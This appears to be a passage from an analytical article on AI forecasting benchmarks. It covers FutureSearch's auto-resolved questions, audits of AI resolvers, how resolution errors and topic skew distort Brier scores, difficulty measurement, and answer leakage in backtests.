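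Gemini made a different error on the road-grant question, which asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from its Safe Streets and Roads for All programme on its awards pages between the same two dates. Gemini opened the current page, saw a "last updated" date inside that window, and used it to resolve the question. But the date shows only that someone changed the page then, not what the page listed. Depending on the prompt, Opus 4.5 either recognized that it could not verify the answer or found copies of the page from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

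Bosse and colleagues found similar weaknesses in nearly all the agents they tried. Agents struggle with using search forms, reading pages that load data only after a click, and finding exact figures in long PDFs. They can usually find the same fact elsewhere, though they sometimes misread the secondary source.

If agents treat missing evidence as a No, their errors will lean toward No. The audit of 100 questions found one error in each direction, so it cannot confirm this. The same bias can occur when people resolve questions. Metaculus warns that a question tips toward No when it takes a lot of research to show that the event occurred.

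### Other audits of automatic resolution

A much larger audit supports the same conclusion. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and compared their answers with Kalshi's own. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others. All three read the same sources, found with a single search. The best model was right 82.4% of the time, and a majority vote was right 82.9% of the time.

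Three models of that quality should reach about 91% accuracy by majority vote if their errors are independent. These three fell short because they often failed on the same questions. Llama was wrong on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong. For example, one question asked whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered No because no source confirmed the rise.

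The models were right on 88.3% of the 978 questions where they agreed and on 57.8% of the 211 where they split. Unanimity was therefore a useful signal, but the models still made about 114 errors on agreed questions, compared with about 89 on split ones. FutureSearch uses Opus as a tiebreaker only when the models disagree, which would have missed more than half of these errors.

Kota also let the models read each other's arguments and vote again, and accuracy was only 76%. He attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models persuading the others, but this can explain very little of it, because the models changed only 88 answers after reading the arguments, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better.

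*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on disputed Polymarket markets, which are harder cases. On Polymarket, a proposed answer stands unless someone disputes it, and unresolved disputes go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. One notorious dispute was over whether the jacket and trousers that President Zelensky wore to a NATO summit were a suit. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final result on 232 of 259 markets, or 89.6%. Some of the mismatches may be voters' errors.

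Two other results are relevant to FutureSearch's design. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 96% of the markets but matched the vote on only 89%, so a model's consistency is weak evidence that it is right. The models were also bad at predicting from the rules alone which markets would end in dispute, with the best scoring 57% when guessing would score 50%. An ambiguity verifier performs much the same task, although many disputes arise because the events are confusing, not the rules.

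| Audit | Questions | AI resolver | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 100 generated questions | Three Gemini 3 Pro agents, plus Opus 4.5 for splits | One expert | 96% |
| Kota | 1,189 Kalshi questions | Majority of three models, one search | Kalshi's answers | 83% |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | DeepSeek V3.1 with web search | Final resolution | 90% |

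These figures cannot be used to rank resolvers because the tests differed. Kota used weaker models and gave each one search, Wen and colleagues picked only disputed markets, and FutureSearch had already thrown out questions that looked hard to resolve. Accuracy also varies by subject. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 89.3% of one set of Polymarket questions correctly, but 99.7% of those about sports. It puts the accuracy of human answers submitted to UMA at 98.2%, which may be slightly too high because UMA automatically accepts any answer that nobody disputes.

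### What wrong answers do to scores

Let p be the forecast and y the true answer, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The Brier score is (p − y)². If the resolver records the opposite answer, the score becomes (p − 1 + y)², and the difference is

(p − 1 + y)² − (p − y)² = (1 − 2y)(1 − 2p).

If wrong answers hit a random share e of the questions, the expected Brier score changes by e times the average of (1 − 2y)(1 − 2p). Here is what that means at 2%, the share of flipped answers in FutureSearch's audit, for an event that really happened:

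| Forecast | Score if recorded as Yes | Score if recorded as No | Expected change at 2% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.020 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | +0.016 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | +0.008 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −0.016 |

A forecaster who knew every outcome would score 0.02 instead of 0. Confident correct forecasts suffer most, and confident mistakes actually benefit.

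For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with Brier score B, the average of (1 − 2y)(1 − 2p) is 1 − 4B, so the expected score becomes e + (1 − 4e)B. Random errors therefore shrink the gap between two such forecasters by a share of 4e, which is 8% when e is 2%. That would not affect most rankings. But by the same method that Bosse and colleagues used, two flips in 100 are also compatible with a true rate of 7%, which would shrink the gap by 28%.

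This formula does not cover questions that should have been annulled but were not, because they have no correct answer to flip. Including them raises or lowers each forecaster's score for reasons unrelated to skill.

### Can a model favour itself?

The formula also assumes that errors are random, but they may not be. Three of the resolver's four agents used Gemini 3 Pro, which was also the best forecaster in the test, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. If Gemini misreads a clause in the same way when it forecasts and when it resolves a question, its forecast will match the recorded answer even though both are wrong. This would improve its score even if it did not recognize its own forecasts.

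Even a few such cases could account for Gemini's lead. If the resolver wrongly recorded No on 2% of the questions, and Gemini had forecast 10% on each of them, the errors would improve Gemini's overall score by 0.016, slightly more than its lead. If GPT-5 had forecast 50% on those questions, the errors would not change its score.

This is close to a worst case, and nothing in the audit suggests that it happened. The resolver could read reports from after the event, which should settle most questions regardless of what the model expected. But an audit that found two flipped answers cannot rule this case out.

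A proper test would score every forecaster twice, once against the Gemini answers and once against answers from people. If errors in the Gemini answers are random, correcting them helps confident, accurate forecasters most, so Gemini's score should improve more than those of its weaker rivals. The test therefore has to compare Gemini's gain with the gain the formula predicts, not just check whose score improves. A smaller gain than predicted, or a loss, would be a warning sign that the Gemini answers favor Gemini. Adding a resolver built on another company's model would also show whether each model family scores unusually well against its own answers.

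*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computers, reports part of this comparison. Human judges checked 245 of the agents' attempts, which GPT-5.6 Terra had also graded. Terra agreed with the human judges on 90.5% of 4,390 decisions and was too generous by 1.9 percentage points on average. A model from another family then graded the same attempts. For forecasting questions, the comparison would have to be made separately for each forecaster.

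People would have the least to check if they reviewed only the questions on which resolvers from different families disagree, but Kota's results suggest that this would miss many shared errors, so they should also check a random sample of the agreed answers. Checking all 1,499 questions by hand would turn up about 30 flipped answers if the 2% rate holds. That is probably enough to expose strong favouritism but not mild favouritism.

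## Which topics and question types get asked

A model's score reflects its skill only on the kinds of events the questions cover, even if every question is sound and every answer correct. About two-thirds of FutureSearch's 1,499 questions are in groups about governments, courts and diplomacy. This mix was an unintended result of the seeds, the end-of-year deadline and what the verifiers would accept.

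### Where the topics come from

Bosse and colleagues sorted their software's questions into 12 clusters by similarity of meaning, then had GPT-5.2 name each cluster.

| Topic (name shortened) | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 22.5% | 337 |
| US government | 12.6% | 189 |
| Economy and markets | 11.7% | 176 |
| International security | 11.2% | 168 |
| Courts | 10.0% | 150 |
| Gaza diplomacy | 8.1% | 121 |
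| Sports and politics | 6.5% | 97 |
| Hurricanes and other extreme weather | 5.6% | 84 |
| Iran's nuclear program | 4.1% | 61 |
| Space launches | 3.9% | 58 |
| COP30 climate talks | 1.9% | 29 |
| Elections | 1.9% | 29 |

The cluster names describe their contents only loosely. The US government cluster includes a question about homicides in Guatemala, the hurricanes cluster includes one about solar flares, and the Gaza cluster includes one about an early Israeli election. Because election questions can fall into other clusters, their true share is probably a little above 1.9%.

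Four-fifths of the seeds were news articles, most of them about events of the previous two weeks. The resulting questions therefore follow recent news, including further charges against the former FBI director James Comey, an executive order on TikTok from 25 September, and the firing of FBI agents in late September. In a different month, Gaza might have had 2% of the questions or 20%. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that news seeds favour current affairs over science and technology, but reply that accurate forecasts of current affairs are clearly valuable. Such forecasts are valuable, but the score does not measure forecasting in general.

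The other fifth of the seeds were revenue forecasts for large American companies, yet no cluster is about companies. Some of the resulting questions may have been grouped under regulation or markets. The deadline probably contributed to this too, because the forecasts were for 2030 and 2035, while the questions had to resolve by December 2025. A long-range subject has to become a question about the next official step, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration will approve an eye treatment by the end of the year.

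Requiring a checkable answer skews the topics in the same direction. Suppose half the drafts are about regulation and half about science, and that 18% of the regulation drafts and 3% of the science drafts pass the verifiers. With these invented rates, the overall pass rate would be close to FutureSearch's 11%, and regulation would make up 86% of the final set. This could happen without any bias in the verifiers, because regulators publish their decisions on a known page.

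News and short deadlines together also make it very common for questions to be about whether an institution will carry out an announced plan within three months. According to Bosse and colleagues, the answer is almost always No, because large institutions are slow. A model that has learned this rule will do well on many questions.

The verifiers could also rate a question "great" even if nobody needed the answer. Bosse and colleagues list relevance to decisions as a secondary quality, so a question about the Haas Formula 1 team's points total can pass as easily as one about a sanctions decision.

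ForecastBench gets its topics from five databases and four platforms. Karger and colleagues aim to draw equally from these nine sources and to spread the questions evenly over subjects within each one. Otherwise, protests and armed conflict from ACLED would dominate, since they make up half of the question bank. An equal share of the 500 ordinary questions would be about 55 per source, but the smallest platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, had only 18 questions in the bank. Karger and colleagues also prefer heavily traded markets, whose questions tend to be better written, but this favors topics that traders enjoy betting on.

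ForecastBench and FutureSearch's benchmark have nearly opposite gaps. The data series in ForecastBench cover temperatures and share prices well, but a template filled from a database won't produce a question about whether a court will consolidate two cases. FutureSearch's agents often write questions of that kind but seldom write one about an ordinary day's weather.

### Why 121 questions can count as nine

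One question about Gaza was whether at least ten hostages would be released alive under a negotiated agreement between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Hamas released all 20 remaining living hostages on 13 October, two days before that period began, so their release did not count. Two other questions were about the number of aid trucks entering Gaza in December and whether more governments would send ships to accompany aid flotillas. The ceasefire behind the hostage release probably affected both of these too, so a forecaster who misjudged it could easily have got all three questions wrong.

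A standard formula shows how much information such a cluster loses. Suppose the scores on n questions each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the average score is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With m independent questions it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For the 121 Gaza questions and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the effective number of questions is 121/13, or about nine. This result is very sensitive to the correlation, since 0.01 would give 55 and 0.3 would give three. At 0.1, the effective number stays below ten however many Gaza questions the software writes.

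If the same correlation of 0.1 applied inside every cluster, with no correlation between clusters, the full set of 1,499 would be worth about 79 independent questions. That estimate is surely too low, because some questions in the same cluster are almost unrelated, such as those about an eye drug and Pakistan's loan from the International Monetary Fund in the regulation cluster. But even a correlation of 0.01 would leave only about 540, and FutureSearch says it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

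For a contest between two models, the correlation that matters is between their score differences. If the models forecast f and g, and the outcome is o, the difference in their Brier scores is f² − g² − 2o(f − g). For given forecasts, the covariance between the differences on questions 1 and 2 is therefore

4(f₁ − g₁)(f₂ − g₂) Cov(o₁, o₂).

These terms largely cancel when the models disagree in no consistent direction, so the cluster distorts the comparison little. But if one model always gives peace a higher probability than the other does, the terms add up, and a single ceasefire can determine which model scores better on the whole cluster.

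To check for repetition, Bosse and colleagues took 15 random pairs of questions from each cluster and had GPT-5.2 rate how similar the questions in each pair were. It rated 70% of the pairs completely different and only 2% quite similar, and found no duplicates. This is good evidence that the questions are not copies of each other, but little evidence about whether their answers are correlated. The hurricane cluster, for example, has separate questions about whether there will be at least 15 named storms, at least four major hurricanes and a minimum total of storm energy. The answers to all three depend on how active the same season is.

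### Calibration by domain

The choice of topics can also change how well calibrated a forecaster appears. In October 2026 *PNAS* published a study by Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University (preprint title *The knowability of the future*). They analyzed about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, in 12 domains and with horizons from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the abstract's main finding that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. According to the abstract, they also found systematic errors in "highly consequential areas".

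According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report from Israel, the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life. After that, forecasts improved mainly because they better distinguished events that would happen from those that would not.

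Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an overall figure. If events given a 60% chance happen 55% of the time in one domain and 65% in another of equal size, the combined calibration looks perfect. How much the errors cancel depends on the mix of topics. In FutureSearch's set, the clusters on international security, Gaza and Iran make up 23% of the questions, and elections only 2%. A forecaster with the platforms' habits would overestimate the chance of Yes in the first group, and there would be very few election questions to offset that error.

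A million questions also cover fewer than a million events, because platforms often list many contracts on the same event. And good calibration does not guarantee good refinement, as Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* A less favorable study of about 2,500 markets, by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University, found Polymarket the least accurate, followed by Kalshi, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* Both studies could be right, since a market can be well calibrated on average and still be inaccurate on a particular kind of event.

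### What hardly anyone asks

Policymakers often want conditional forecasts, such as how likely a recession is if a tariff passes. Testing these takes many questions, because a question can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, a benchmark needs an average of five questions for every one it can score. Bosse and colleagues leave conditional forecasts to future work, although one of their questions is worded as a conditional: if the US government shuts down, will at least three states pay to keep national parks open?

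ForecastBench comes closer with its paired questions, because the four probabilities for a pair of events A and B imply a conditional forecast:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / [P(A and B) + P(A and not B)].

The program pairs questions from the same source without looking for an interesting connection between them, so many of the implied conditionals are useless. Karger and colleagues also left the pairs out of the human question set because forecasters' time is expensive, so there is no human score for comparison.

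Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters already equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and therefore thinks the main open problem is now whether that success carries over to other types. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They are working on a new test.

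Causal questions are even harder. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election, then a Democratic victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. Researchers can't rerun a real election with a different winner, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This lets them check answers to causal questions, but skill at forecasting a game may not transfer to forecasting an economy.

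Alexander also singles out AI progress, which leading forecasters, human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. The *PNAS* study found the opposite bias for technology as a whole. Both findings can hold if most technology questions are about events like product launches, which often run late, but the difference suggests that even "technology" is too broad a category.

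Long-range questions are rare because few people will still care how a model did by the time the answers are known. ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead, but only on its data series. Long-range questions are also hard to write precisely. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, gives the example of a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The 1964 forecast had no standard for how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable.

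FutureSearch's software aims for questions with uncertain outcomes, and the Brier score gives little reason to add rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 3% overestimates it threefold but worsens their expected score by only 0.0004. Saying 60% when the true chance is 70% worsens it by 0.01, which is 25 times as much. For a pandemic or a nuclear accident, the threefold error could matter far more than the other one. The logarithmic score handles rare events better because its penalty for the first error is a bit over two-fifths of its penalty for the second. Even so, in a set of 400 questions about events with a 1% chance, only about four of the events would happen.

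Most of these benchmarks also ask mainly yes-or-no questions. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) object to this narrow range and built a benchmark called FORECAST that also asks when something will happen and how large a quantity will be. A yes-or-no question about a single threshold, such as 2.05 billion bushels for US corn stocks, leaves out most of what a forecaster believes about the quantity.

### Ways to balance a question set

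The most direct remedy is to stratify the seeds by setting a quota for each domain before generating anything. Bosse and colleagues suggest concentrating on high-impact subjects such as biosecurity and AI development. Quotas are harder to fill in domains that yield few usable questions. At the invented 3% pass rate for science, 100 finished questions would take about 3,300 drafts and 17,000 agent runs to refine and check them. Relaxing the verifiers would reduce those numbers but make the science questions worse than the rest.

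Reweighting needs no new questions. If all 12 of FutureSearch's topics counted equally, each election question would have nearly 12 times the weight of a regulation question. If the questions were all independent, this would lower the effective number of questions from 1,499 to about 900, because the result would depend heavily on the few questions in small topics. If questions within each topic had a correlation of 0.1, it would raise the effective number from 79 to 107, because the extra questions in large topics would add little information. Someone would therefore have to estimate that correlation to find the most precise weights. People will also disagree about which subjects matter most, and so about which weights are most useful. Reweighting can't make up for a lack of conditional questions if the set has almost none.

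Reporting scores by domain avoids the need to choose weights, but it leaves few questions in each domain. On 29 election questions with true chances of 70%, a perfect forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard errors only if the rival forecasts about 36% or lower on every question. Testing 12 topics separately also gives roughly a 46% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level, if the tests are independent. Three or four broad groups, chosen before the results are known, would be a reasonable compromise. Resampling whole clusters of related questions, instead of single questions, would give error bars that account for the correlation between them.

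## How hard the questions are and whether they separate models

A question can separate two forecasters only if the better one has reason to give a different probability. Asking whether Germany will still have a chancellor next week doesn't separate them, because every sensible forecast is close to 100%. Asking whether a fair coin will land heads doesn't either, because everyone knows the probability is 50%.

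But a forecast of 50% can also come from ignorance. Suppose a weak forecaster gives each of 100 bills in parliament a 50% chance of passing, while a stronger one has worked out which half have an 80% chance and which half have a 20% chance. The stronger forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.16, against 0.25 for the weaker one. The most useful questions look uncertain at first and become less so with research and thought.

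The share of Yes answers does not show how many questions are like that. Let π be the best probability anyone could give on a question. Across a set with base rate ō,

ō(1 − ō) = variance of π + average of π(1 − π).

The left side is the Brier score from always answering the base rate, and the last term is the best score anyone can expect. The variance of π is therefore the most a forecaster can expect to improve on the base rate. When 30% of the questions resolve Yes, no improvement is possible if every event had a 30% chance, but the possible improvement is the full 0.21 if a perfect forecaster could have known every outcome in advance.

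A set also needs a range of difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) explains that a school test must have enough items at each level to measure both weak and strong students precisely. Bosse and colleagues want forecasting questions that are neither so easy nor so hard that everyone scores alike. School test makers usually try items out on students first, but that doesn't work for a question about next month, because the trial can't be scored until the answer is known.

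### More No than Yes

FutureSearch's agents aimed for questions with a probability between 30% and 70%. Of the 1,494 questions that got an answer, 436 (29.2%) resolved Yes. Bosse and colleagues point out that about 30% of Metaculus questions also resolve Yes.

The share of questions that resolve Yes is quite different in other machine-written sets. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* introduces FABench, a set of 287 questions, 254 of them written by agents. Overall, 62% resolved Yes, ranging from 49% for economic questions to 78% for technology questions. The share therefore depends heavily on how the software picks events and thresholds.

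On FutureSearch's set, the models expected too many events to happen. Their average forecasts lay between 37% and 42%, which is 8 to 13 percentage points too high. A crude correction would have helped them all. If c is the gap between a model's average forecast and the base rate, subtracting c from every forecast changes the average Brier score to

average of (f − c − o)² = average of (f − o)² − c².

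(Some forecasts would fall below zero, but raising those to zero only improves the score.) The gain is between 0.006 and 0.016, compared with GPT-5's lead of 0.006 over GPT-5 Mini. Nobody knows the base rate of a new set in advance, but a guess of Metaculus' 30% would have been almost exactly right.

### Announced plans

Questions about whether an institution will soon carry out an announced plan almost always resolve No, so taking announcements at face value may explain part of the lean toward Yes. Bosse and colleagues mention questions about agreements between Canada Post and its union, and about European Union policy deadlines.

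They do not count these questions, so this example uses invented shares. Suppose these questions make up 20% of the set and 5% of them resolve Yes. A forecaster who says 40% on each has an expected penalty (0.40 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.12 higher per question than one who says 5%. Averaged over the whole set, the difference is about 0.025, which is more than the 0.015 by which Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5. A model could therefore gain a lead that large by giving these questions low probabilities, without knowing anything about Canada Post.

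A good forecaster should know that institutions are slow, but the set would test this one lesson about 300 times. The lesson may not apply to other sets. Many of FABench's technology questions are also about whether an announced event, such as a model release, will happen as planned, and 78% of the questions in that domain resolved Yes.

The same doubt applies to newer results. FutureSearch reports that most of Claude Opus 5's largest wins on its latest question set came from skeptical forecasts on questions with deadlines, where the answer turned out to be No. It takes this as a sign of research skill. That may well be right, but a model that gave lower probabilities to anything happening by a deadline would have many of the same wins.

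Deadline questions that resolve Yes help distinguish good judgment from a habit of saying No. A forecaster who gave 10% to both the Nigerian strike and the Brazilian recycling bill would have scored 0.01 on the strike, which did not happen, and 0.81 on the bill, which passed. FutureSearch's stronger system gave 30% and 70%, scoring 0.09 on each. Liptay and colleagues had experts review 130 of the Opus 4.6 agent's worst forecasts, and they found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Some came from misjudging whether leaders would follow through on their plans. Others came from sticking to a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it, as a forecaster who habitually says No would.

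### Results for five models

Bosse and colleagues tested five models on the full set of questions. Someone who always answered 29.2% would have scored 0.207, and the last column shows how far each model improved on that score.

| Forecasting model | Model that did the research | Brier score (95% interval) | Calibration error | Refinement | Improvement on base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 (0.123–0.146) | 0.013 | 0.085 | 35% |
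| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 (0.141–0.157) | 0.018 | 0.076 | 28% |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 (0.146–0.163) | 0.015 | 0.067 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 (0.155–0.176) | 0.022 | 0.063 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 (0.168–0.191) | 0.026 | 0.054 | 13% |

The question set clearly separates these models. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first in every sample, and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of them.

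However, the models were not tested under equal conditions. Gemini 3 Pro came out too late to do its own research in October 2025, so it forecast later than the others, using GPT-5's October research and with the October date in its prompt. If it had not learned any outcomes in training, this fairly compares its judgment with GPT-5's, but doesn't test its research. Gemini 3 Pro also resolved most of the questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did their own research, so the gap between them reflects both research and judgment. Reasoning settings also differed, with GPT-5 on low, GPT-5 Mini on medium, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's extended reasoning switched off.

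The 35% improvement also falls, to 30% on the smaller set's base rate, when Liptay and colleagues remove 82 questions with problems such as ambiguous rules or outcomes that someone could have known before the question was asked. On the remaining 1,417 questions, the original Gemini 3 Pro forecasts score 0.138. This average and the one for the full set imply that Gemini 3 Pro scored only about 0.06 on the removed questions, so they were probably much easier than the rest.

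### Newer models

These are late-2025 models, and later ones do better. On the 1,417 questions, an Opus 4.6 agent that did its own research scored 0.131, which is 34% better than the base rate. FutureSearch's stronger system, which combines several runs and corrects for known biases, scored 0.119 on 1,367 of them. Liptay and colleagues warn that they may have fitted this system too closely to these questions.

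FutureSearch's newest set of automatically generated and resolved questions has 2,386 questions, including 371 that ask for a number. Claude Opus 5 leads the eight individual models on the yes-or-no questions. Claude Opus 4.8 is second with a score of 0.130, and GPT-6 Astra scores 0.137. In FutureSearch's pairwise tests on all the questions, the set separates 21 of the 28 pairs of models, but not Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra ran at a low reasoning setting and both Claude models at a very high one, so the order may partly reflect those settings.

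FABench looks harder. It reports scores on a scale where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% gets 50. The best result, from GPT-6 Astra, converts to a Brier score of 0.173. That is 31% better than always forecasting 50%, but only 27% better than always forecasting the base rate of 62%. GPT-6 Astra is newer and stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, yet it improved on the base rate by less than Gemini 3 Pro did on FutureSearch's original set. This could be because FABench's questions leave less room for skill, or because the models missed available evidence.

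### The subquestion experiment

Bosse and colleagues also tested whether more effort improves forecasts on their questions. An agent broke each of 500 randomly chosen questions into three to five smaller ones. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, and Gemini 3 Pro then made its final forecasts with access to the results. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

The paper calls the improvement significant, but the version with subquestions won in 94.4% of resamples, equivalent to a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.11, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The extra research also mostly took place on 23 October, two days after the main research, which can matter a lot for some questions. For example, the Nigerian union suspended its warning strike on 22 October, so only the later research could have found this.

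The breakdown of the scores suggests that later news was not the main cause, however:

| | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without subquestions | 0.141 | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| With subquestions | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

The whole gain came from better calibration. Refinement fell, although fresh information should raise it by helping a model tell which events will happen. If both sets of forecasts had been perfectly recalibrated in hindsight, the version without subquestions would have scored better, at about 0.115 against 0.124 (lower is better).

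So the experiment is weak evidence that these questions reward deeper research. Perhaps the extra material just lowered the probability Gemini 3 Pro gave to Yes across questions. A better test would collect all the research on the same day and compare subquestions with an equal amount of ordinary research, after recalibrating both sets of forecasts on other questions.

### What a sensible ranking proves

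Bosse and colleagues argue that their benchmark rewards intelligence. Their evidence is that larger models beat smaller ones from the same family and the newest model came first. This counts against the scores being mostly noise. The order alone is not strong evidence, since five models in random order would match this pattern one time in 20, but the gaps between the scores are large enough to make luck very unlikely.

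The ranking of the five models doesn't show which ability the questions measure, because a trivia quiz or an algebra exam would probably rank them in much the same way. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found that intelligence also consistently predicted people's forecasting accuracy in a geopolitical tournament. A test of judgment should therefore correlate with general ability, but so should many tests that don't involve forecasting.

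Giving every model the same evidence is more informative. When Liptay and colleagues supplied the research, Grok 4.20's very low refinement rose from 0.039 to 0.056, so much of its weakness was in finding evidence. Its Brier score barely changed, from 0.165 to 0.163, because worse calibration offset most of the gain.

FABench compared eight models with and without search tools. Calculated from its results, the models' final accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.79 with their accuracy without tools and 0.57 with the number of pages they read. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate without tools, finished fourth while reading less than one page per question. The FABench paper argues that research effort matters more for the ranking than prior knowledge, but its evidence is about the gain from searching, which has a rank correlation of 0.83 with pages read and only 0.24 with accuracy without tools.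 Eight models are too few to say whether research effort or prior knowledge matters more for the ranking.

### Estimating difficulty from the answers

Exam designers have a more direct way to tell whether questions separate people, called item response theory. In a common version, a person of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a is 3, increasing ability from half a unit below b to half a unit above it raises the chance of success from 18% to 82%. If a is 0.3, the same increase raises it only from 46% to 54%.

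Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted this to forecasts from 241 regular participants in the Good Judgment Project. They warn that new forecasting questions may not measure ability as well as old ones, and they let each question get easier or harder as its deadline approaches. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, built a version based on the Brier score, which gives more weight to questions that better separate strong forecasters from weak ones. Its skill estimates from three years of the project predicted forecasters' fourth-year Brier scores better than their earlier average scores did. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, an analysis of 1,194 forecasters, also estimates each question's irreducible uncertainty separately from its difficulty.

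Five models are far too few to estimate such parameters for 1,499 questions. Running each model many times would not help much, because all its runs share the same knowledge. A single ability score would also lump research and judgment together.

Luck is another problem, because each question has only one outcome. One FABench question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave this a chance of 72% to 99%, in line with industry forecasts, but the film took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. On that question, knowing more about the film industry probably made a forecast worse. But removing every question like this would reward overconfidence, because the remaining questions would be those on which confident experts were right.

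The same problem makes it hard to interpret lists of "hard" questions. Liptay and colleagues picked 200 questions on which earlier Gemini 3 Pro runs had scored badly or disagreed, and had Opus 4.6 forecast each one eight times. All eight runs were on the wrong side of 50% for 89 questions and on the right side for 36, and they split on the other 75. Some of the 89 may have been too hard for the model, but others probably had unlikely outcomes. If an event with a 20% chance happens, eight runs that correctly forecast 20% all end up on the wrong side of 50%.

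On FABench, the models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25 on 76 of the 287 questions, both with and without search tools. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only ever said 25% or 75% would also score worse than 0.25 on about a quarter of the questions, so this result doesn't by itself show that the models forecast badly.

Since outcomes arrive late and are partly luck, FutureSearch has an AI verifier judge beforehand whether better research and judgment should improve the forecast. The verifier is in effect predicting how well a question will separate good forecasters from weak ones, and models are bad at this kind of prediction in at least one other field. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), 42 models predicted how well reading-test items separate strong students from weak ones. The average of their predictions had a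 rank correlation of −0.06 with the values estimated from real students, which is no better than guessing. Forecasting questions may be easier to judge, especially for an agent that can search the web. FutureSearch could test its verifier by having its models also forecast a random sample of the rejected questions, then checking whether those separate the models less well than the accepted ones.

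## Backtests on past events and the leakage problem

It takes months to learn from live questions whether a change to a forecasting bot's prompt helped. A backtest avoids the wait because it uses questions about events that have already happened and tries to limit the model to what people knew at some earlier date. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a backtest with 1,907 resolved questions. A full run costs about $2,000 and produces every score within hours. Two versions of a bot can also answer the same questions from the same evidence, so changes in the news can't explain a difference in their scores. FutureSearch used this method to measure its own system's lead over the best single-model agent in the comparison at 0.010, give or take 0.003. A live tournament season, with a few hundred questions, would give a much less precise estimate.

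Backtest scores mean little if the answers leak to the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that answers can leak through the model's training data, its search engine, and the wording and selection of the questions. Developers can exploit these leaks without intending to, by keeping whatever changes raise the score.

### Knowledge past the cutoff

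Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for most models, mainly to tell users when answers may be out of date. The training data may still contain later material. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it had no information about a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this isn't proof, because newspapers had reported plans for the visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

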